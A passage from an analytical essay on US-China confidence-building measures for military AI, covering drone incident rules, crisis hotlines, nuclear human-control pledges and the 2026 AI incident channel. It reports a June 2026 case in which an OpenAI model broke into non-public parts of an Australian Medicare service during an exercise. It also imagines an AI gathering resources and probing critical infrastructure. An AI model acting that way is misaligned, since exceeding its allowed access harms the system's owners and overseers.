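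Even then, the Americans would not have known whether the pilot meant to hit the drone or had orders to. Russia later gave both pilots medals, which suggests it approved of the interception but doesn't show it planned a collision. With an autonomous drone, the Americans might also have been unsure why their own aircraft acted as it did. If the drone had turned into the fighter's path, they might have needed days to learn whether it was avoiding something or malfunctioning. To be honest in an early call, they would have had to admit they didn't know, and the Russians might not have believed them.

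The agreement would probably not have prevented the Reaper collision. In CNAS's *Autonomy and International Stability* (2024), Shugart says that confidence-building measures likely would not have done so, because nothing stops a state from violating an agreement when it wants to. Russia was still hostile to the flights in June 2024, when its defence minister called for measures to respond promptly to "provocations" by American drones over the Black Sea, according to The Moscow Times (2024).

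### From an idea to draft rules

Kahn's proposal was quite general, and some of the detailed work that followed came from a philanthropic project. The charity Founders Pledge, through its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an autonomous incidents agreement was feasible. A fund run by the German charity Effektiv Spenden gave another $100,000 for a workshop to test the ideas. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes the workshop, which brought together officials, officers, academics and AI company staff in Washington in 2023. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

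The draft paper for the workshop covered all uncrewed systems, including remotely piloted ones, because an observer cannot tell from a distance whether software or a person is controlling a system. Its clause-by-clause review of the existing rules also revealed the gap in the 2014 memorandum, which a general appeal to the Cold War precedent would not have done.

Participants then played out a crisis set in 2030. China was holding live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who ran the exercise, divided the participants into groups and asked them how the crisis might unfold with different confidence-building measures already in place.

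According to Breaking Defense, Shugart argues that the United States and its allies should adopt such measures even if China refuses to, or agrees and then ignores them. The United States would give up little, since it would probably program its drones to follow them anyway. A public declaration would also put some pressure on Beijing, and even if Chinese drones behaved unpredictably, careful American ones would cause fewer accidents. Shugart acknowledges that, based on the exercises, the measures might not work in a full-blown crisis.

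An exercise like this is good for finding ambiguous rules and choices the drafters hadn't anticipated, but it can't measure how much an agreement would reduce the chance of war. A few groups in one fictional crisis are too small a sample, and experts in Washington may guess wrong about what China's leaders would do. The case for acting alone rests mainly on Shugart's reasons, which readers can assess without the game.

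In 2024, Shugart recommended that the United States first declare, ideally together with allies, that it will apply the existing rules to uncrewed craft. It would then negotiate small amendments with China, and later a fuller agreement that would require each side to provide radio frequencies for contacting its drones where feasible, avoid blinding the other side's navigation sensors and control systems, and keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Shugart also wants a way to signal that a drone has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer has effective control of it. This would be especially useful for the problem Kahn raised, because it would let a government disown a drone's behaviour before anyone responds to it.

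In the CNAS report, Shugart advises negotiators to focus on what the other side can check, such as a drone's position, movements, markings and broadcasts. He says it cannot readily check rules of engagement, which is a problem for the shoot-second posture. Nuclear weapons aboard a drone are also hard to check for, but he recommends banning them anyway. Either side could suspend every measure except the nuclear ban at any time, so the rules could disappear just as a crisis begins. An announced suspension would at least serve as a warning.

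### Hotlines for general-purpose models

Another 2023 workshop, organised by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, extended the idea beyond drones to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Shoker and colleagues report that participants proposed crisis hotlines to help governments find out who or what was responsible for an escalation. A hotline might also help when fake media circulates, as in March 2022, when a fabricated video showed Ukraine's president telling soldiers to surrender.

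Participants also proposed a shared database of international security incidents caused by foundation models, similar to those in aviation and cybersecurity. They did not settle whether an "incident" should include a dangerous new ability that a laboratory discovers in testing, or only actual misuse. They also left open why companies would report accurately, and how they could do so without exposing trade secrets or users' data.

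Past accidents suggest that accurate reporting would be difficult even with goodwill. Decades after a formal investigation, specialists still disagree about whether the crew of the USS Vincennes mainly trusted its combat system too little or too much. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew overrode a correct identification. Shoker and colleagues write that the system first misidentified the airliner and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. Specialists also disputed a 2021 UN report's description of a Turkish-made drone in Libya as a lethal autonomous weapon.

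Christian Ruhl, who manages the fund that paid for the CNAS study, combined the military and civilian ideas in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline* (2024). He imagines an American drone losing contact with its swarm in the South China Sea, where the US military might want to tell China that the drone's behavior is unintended. He also imagines China learning that an advanced AI system in a third country has begun accumulating resources on stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. The two governments could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on the lines they have. Ruhl suggests they could also notify each other of major training runs, as the 1971 accidents agreement required for certain missile launches.

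The swarm example is the stronger of the two. The American military would know whose drone it was and could immediately give useful information about it. In the other case, neither government would control the system, and the call would help only if one of them knew how to stop it or could reach someone who did.

### Incentives to break the rules

Agreements have not ended dangerous encounters. The United States and China set up regular maritime consultations in 1998 and added the memorandum in 2014, but in October 2023 a Chinese fighter made dangerous high-speed manoeuvres around an American B-52 bomber over the South China Sea (*The U.S.-China Crisis Waiting to Happen*, Foreign Affairs, 2025). Soviet warships also shouldered American ones in the 1980s, years after the 1972 agreement. Shugart responds that the 1972 agreement did reduce the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions,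 which is all its supporters should have expected.

A state may also have good military reasons to cheat. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of submarines in the First World War, which could follow prize law only by surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. Governments failed to adapt the law, and unrestricted submarine warfare followed. Today, a navy that relies on missiles gains a large advantage by striking first, so its commanders may not want to let the enemy fire first. Even in peacetime, a rival may harass a drone to see how its software reacts.

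Horowitz and Scharre recommend rules that put the violator at a disadvantage. An army that kills soldiers who surrender, for instance, gives the enemy a reason to fight to the end. An equivalent for drones is harder to find. A drone that shoots back would punish an attacker, but someone who harasses a drone without shooting, roughly as happened to the Reaper, might face no consequences.

There is also some reason to doubt that rules should protect drones as strongly as crewed aircraft. Shugart observes that governments can lose a drone without the anger that follows a death, so they might use drones to pressure each other without going to war. He calls this a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. If an agreement treated destroying a drone as a grave violation, leaders might feel obliged to respond more forcefully. A sensible agreement would therefore ban the harassment of drones while leaving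 room for a mild response to it.

### Whether Beijing would answer

The most serious objection to a hotline is that China often doesn't answer. The United States and China have had a line between their presidents since 1998, and they agreed on a defence telephone link in 2008. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed into American airspace, US defence secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call China's defence minister, who refused the call. Freeman and McFarland trace this pattern back to 1999 in *Seatbelts for Speeders* (2026).

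| Event | American attempt at contact | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental US bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | President Clinton called Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days |
| Collision of a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter, 2001 | The US ambassador called the foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours |
| Seizure of a US underwater drone, 2016 | Radio messages asked for its return | The Chinese ship acknowledged them, then ignored them |
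| Chinese fear of a US attack before the 2020 election | Milley used the defence link | His counterpart took the call |
| Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, 2022 | Austin and Milley tried to reach their counterparts | Neither got through |
| Balloon shootdown, 2023 | Austin used the defence link | The defence minister refused |

Freeman and McFarland argue that Chinese leaders see hotlines as seatbelts for a speeding driver. If the United States feels protected against accidents, it may operate more boldly near China, which Beijing wants to prevent. Chinese strategists also write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call might waste. In addition, junior officials risk accusations of foreign influence if they talk to foreigners, so nobody wants to answer a call until the top leadership has agreed on a position, which can take days.

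When the 2020 call succeeded, China feared an imminent American attack and wanted to know whether one was coming. By the same logic, Beijing might well answer if a malfunctioning American swarm were heading for its coast. It would have less reason to answer if its own drone had caused the accident, or if it had just seized an American one.

Ruhl replies that China's record is a reason to work harder at building a shared habit of using hotlines, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. This argument is weaker if Freeman and McFarland are right that China leaves calls unanswered partly because silence serves its interests, since more practice won't change that. Confidence-building measures for military AI do have some Chinese support. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, argued for them in 2020 and cited the 1972 agreement. American and Chinese experts have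 also met since 2019 in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University convene, and members of both delegations wrote *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* together.

Freeman and McFarland think the United States should keep negotiating but stop relying on these lines in a crisis. They favour channels that China is less likely to cut off, such as quiet regular meetings and unofficial contacts, which helped pass on China's fears in 2020. They also take up Ruhl's suggestion of a text-based hotline on which the recipient can acknowledge a message without replying to it. A junior Chinese officer could then confirm receipt without speaking for the leadership. This might be enough when a drone has gone astray, since the other side most urgently needs to learn that nobody ordered it to attack.

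## What governments have agreed since 2022

Three of the five governments Kahn addressed had already accepted most of the first commitment she proposed. On 29 July 2022, the United States, Britain and France submitted a joint paper to a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about using nuclear weapons (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, American Journal of International Law, 2023). The American Nuclear Posture Review used much the same wording that autumn, shortly before Kahn's article appeared.

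The three governments went further than Kahn's launch rule, since "informing" seems to cover early warning. But their clause doesn't mention uncrewed vehicles, and the three were allies that already kept humans in charge. Getting China and Russia to agree would be harder.

### A nuclear clause that disappeared

In February 2023 the US State Department tried to get more states to make the promise. At REAIM, a summit in The Hague on responsible military AI, it released a non-binding list of good practices that any state could endorse. The list included the nuclear clause almost word for word. According to the American Journal of International Law, this clause was the only significant innovation, since the rest followed existing Pentagon and NATO principles.

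The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* omitted the clause. By 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, the original twelve sets of practices had become ten measures, none of which mentions nuclear weapons. Steene and Jenks's 2023 paper, *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, comments on the text paragraph by paragraph but does not discuss the missing clause, although Steene helped to develop the declaration. Perhaps the clause seemed out of place because few of the states Washington hoped to attract had nuclear weapons. The three-power promise still stood, so the immediate loss was small, but the United States gave up a text that another nuclear power could have joined without negotiating a new one.

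The final declaration addresses automation bias, which Kahn's launch rule leaves unresolved. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use military AI to understand its limits and resist this bias. States should also test systems throughout their working lives and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. These measures apply to all military AI, so they would cover warning software too. But a rival would learn little about whether a state had followed them. Steene and Jenks explain that the transparency measure requires a state to open its systems to its own defence staff, not to outsiders.

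China did join a broader call to action at the same summit. Fifty-seven governments agreed to it, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia, which the organisers had not invited. Among other things, they promised to continue a global dialogue and invited states to write national principles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) notes that the Blueprint for Action from the 2024 REAIM summit refers to nuclear weapons. It adds that although AI had advanced quickly, efforts to govern its use in nuclear weapons still centred on keeping a human in the loop.

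### Biden and Xi in 2024

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House account quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026). This is the official step closest to what Kahn wanted, because two rivals took it together and it directly concerned nuclear weapons.

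The statement is also narrower than the 2022 promise. It does not restrict software that assesses a warning or recommends an alert level, because such software informs the decision without making it. Even on launches, the wording is looser than Kahn's "final human confirmation". A leader who had switched on an automatic retaliation system before a crisis could argue that a human made the decision when the system was switched on.

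Both militaries appear to be using AI in ways the statement does not rule out. Lora Saalman of SIPRI wrote in February 2026 that the statement was an important point of agreement, even as both countries showed signs of bringing AI further into nuclear and related systems (AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026)). The following month, the commander of US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, called AI and machine learning "now integral" to its mission, as Daryl Kimball reports in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). The commander was speaking of analysing vast streams of data and did not specify which ones, so the remark doesn't prove that machine learning is now used to detect incoming missiles. But it does make it harder to defend Kahn's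 2022 premise that no country used machine learning in nuclear command and control.

### Red lines and a shared definition

In early September 2026, two participants in the unofficial Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue published proposals that went beyond the Biden-Xi statement. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution argued that, in both the United States and China, only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under a hacker's control, and the target country could struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

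Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed two similar red lines. AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons, and it should never autonomously attack nuclear command systems. Jiang also wanted protections for energy, finance and healthcare.

Kahn's 2022 commitments concern each state's control over its own weapons. Sisson and Jiang add a rule against letting software interfere with the other side's control. This matters because a government that loses contact with its nuclear forces may mistake the loss for the start of an attack. Requiring human confirmation also gives little protection if leaders can no longer transmit their orders.

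Jiang also proposed a dedicated military hotline for AI incidents. In his example, one country's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates. Over the hotline, a government could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The option to say that it is still investigating may be the most useful, since a government may not know within the first few minutes why its software acted as it did.

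Jiang also called for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different amounts of autonomy. Without one, both could sincerely claim to be keeping the Biden-Xi promise even if one military required a person to approve every target and the other treated a person activating the system hours earlier as sufficient control.

By mid-September, neither government had publicly endorsed these proposals, though Chinese officials had made some sympathetic statements. In June, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, told a UN meeting that weapons should remain under human control and that military AI could increase the risk of miscalculation.

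### The September 2026 incident channel

The two governments then quickly agreed to a less specific idea, an AI incident alert system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion. Xi began a state visit to Washington on 23 September, and Beijing had accepted the proposal by the end of the visit.

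The official texts are short and nearly identical. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council used the same phrase with "AI" in place of "SI", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). "Super intelligence" is President Donald Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the two texts probably mean the same thing. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to systems far more capable than people. If American officials ever read it that way, an incident involving an ordinary autonomous boat would fall outside the agreement.

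China's account of the talks also included the principle that AI must stay under human control, but it didn't mention nuclear weapons. The published September texts therefore added nothing to what Biden and Xi had agreed on nuclear matters.

The channel did not appear to be finished by mid-November. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish it and he expected the dialogue to cover testing advanced models and ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, which incidents the governments would have to report or what either should do after an alert. China's public summary did not mention model testing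 or human authority over decisions.

It is also unclear whether the channel covers military incidents. The term "AI incidents" is broad enough to include them, and Lonergan describes the American proposal as a way to notify the other side of AI-related national security incidents. But finance and trade officials have led the work. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue took place within the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). During Xi's visit, the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026)). Officers might therefore use a different channel after a drone collision.

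An incident in June 2026 shows how hard it is to set a threshold. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed records tied to individual patients. Washington could reasonably have decided that Beijing had no need to know, even though an American model had broken into a foreign government's system. If the same model had entered a Chinese government system, an early warning might have kept Beijing from mistaking the intrusion for an American cyberattack. But the warning would also have revealed weaknesses in Beijing's defences and what American models could do, so Washington would have had a reason to hesitate.

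Lonergan argues that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control. They do not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and they have no means of enforcement or verification. They may, however, reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making the two rivals less opaque to each other.

The 1963 hotline did not oblige anyone to call, so by Cold War standards the lack of enforcement is not a serious defect. The lack of a threshold for notification is a bigger problem. The 1971 accidents agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of certain incidents that could create a risk of nuclear war. The United States and China could adopt a similar test for AI, which would exclude the Medicare case but include an autonomous attack on a nuclear command network. Even with a clear threshold, China might not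 answer, given its record with earlier hotlines.

### Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to draw up an action plan for a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Xi seemed keener than Trump on rules for AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported their positions the same day.

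Bessent described a much more specific result on American television the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

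If his account is accurate, the agreement extends to conventional weapons, which Kahn's 2022 commitments and the Biden-Xi statement did not cover. But his three versions differ. A rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing whether to fire at another drone, while a rule for "major" operations might not. A nuclear strike would surely count as major, but requiring a human to be "involved" is weaker than requiring human "control", because a human can be involved in an operation by approving a plan that software then carries out alone.

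Bessent gave this account in a television interview, not in a text the two governments had agreed on. An oral understanding may still matter to two presidents who expected to meet again in mid-December, but it is of little use to the officers who would have to apply it, because they need to know which operations it covers.

### The call from the ban-treaty states

On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on every nuclear-armed country to keep its weapons under human control and warned about the risks of bringing AI into nuclear command and control. Their appeal was wider than Kahn's because it included India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea as well as the five major powers. All nine boycotted the conference, according to 95.5 WSB's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026). The appeal does not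 bind them, but it shows what many states without nuclear weapons want.

### How the steps compare with Kahn's proposal

The table compares the steps that involved at least one nuclear power. The first three coverage columns correspond to Kahn's 2022 article, and the last corresponds to the proposals for incident agreements.

| Step | Who joined | Launch decisions | Early warning | Uncrewed platforms | Incident contact |
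|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-control clause, July 2022 | US, UK, France | Yes | Probably, through "informing" | No | No |
| Draft US declaration, February 2023 | US only | Yes | Probably, through "informing" | No | No |
| Final declaration, November 2023 | 32 states at first | No | Only general rules for military AI | No | No |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | US, China | Yes | No | No | No |
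| Trump-Xi texts, September 2026 | US, China | No | No | No | Yes, but undefined |
| Shenzhen agreement as Bessent described it, November 2026 | US, China | Yes, as major operations | Unclear | No | No |

Four of the five powers have therefore accepted some form of human control over nuclear use, though never in one joint text. Russia is missing from every row, although it previously had the automated Perimeter system and is developing the Poseidon drone. None of these texts advances Kahn's second commitment, to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms. That commitment would probably require more of Russia than of the others, and it would limit what the United States could do with the B-21 bomber.

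Kahn's article cannot have prompted the July 2022 promise, which came first. The State Department's draft of February 2023 followed her article by three months, but its nuclear clause repeats the wording of the 2022 promise. Later official statements do not mention her. Similar ideas had circulated in Washington since at least March 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI endorsed them. Kahn and her colleagues helped develop and publicise these ideas, but there is no good evidence that her article caused any of the agreements.
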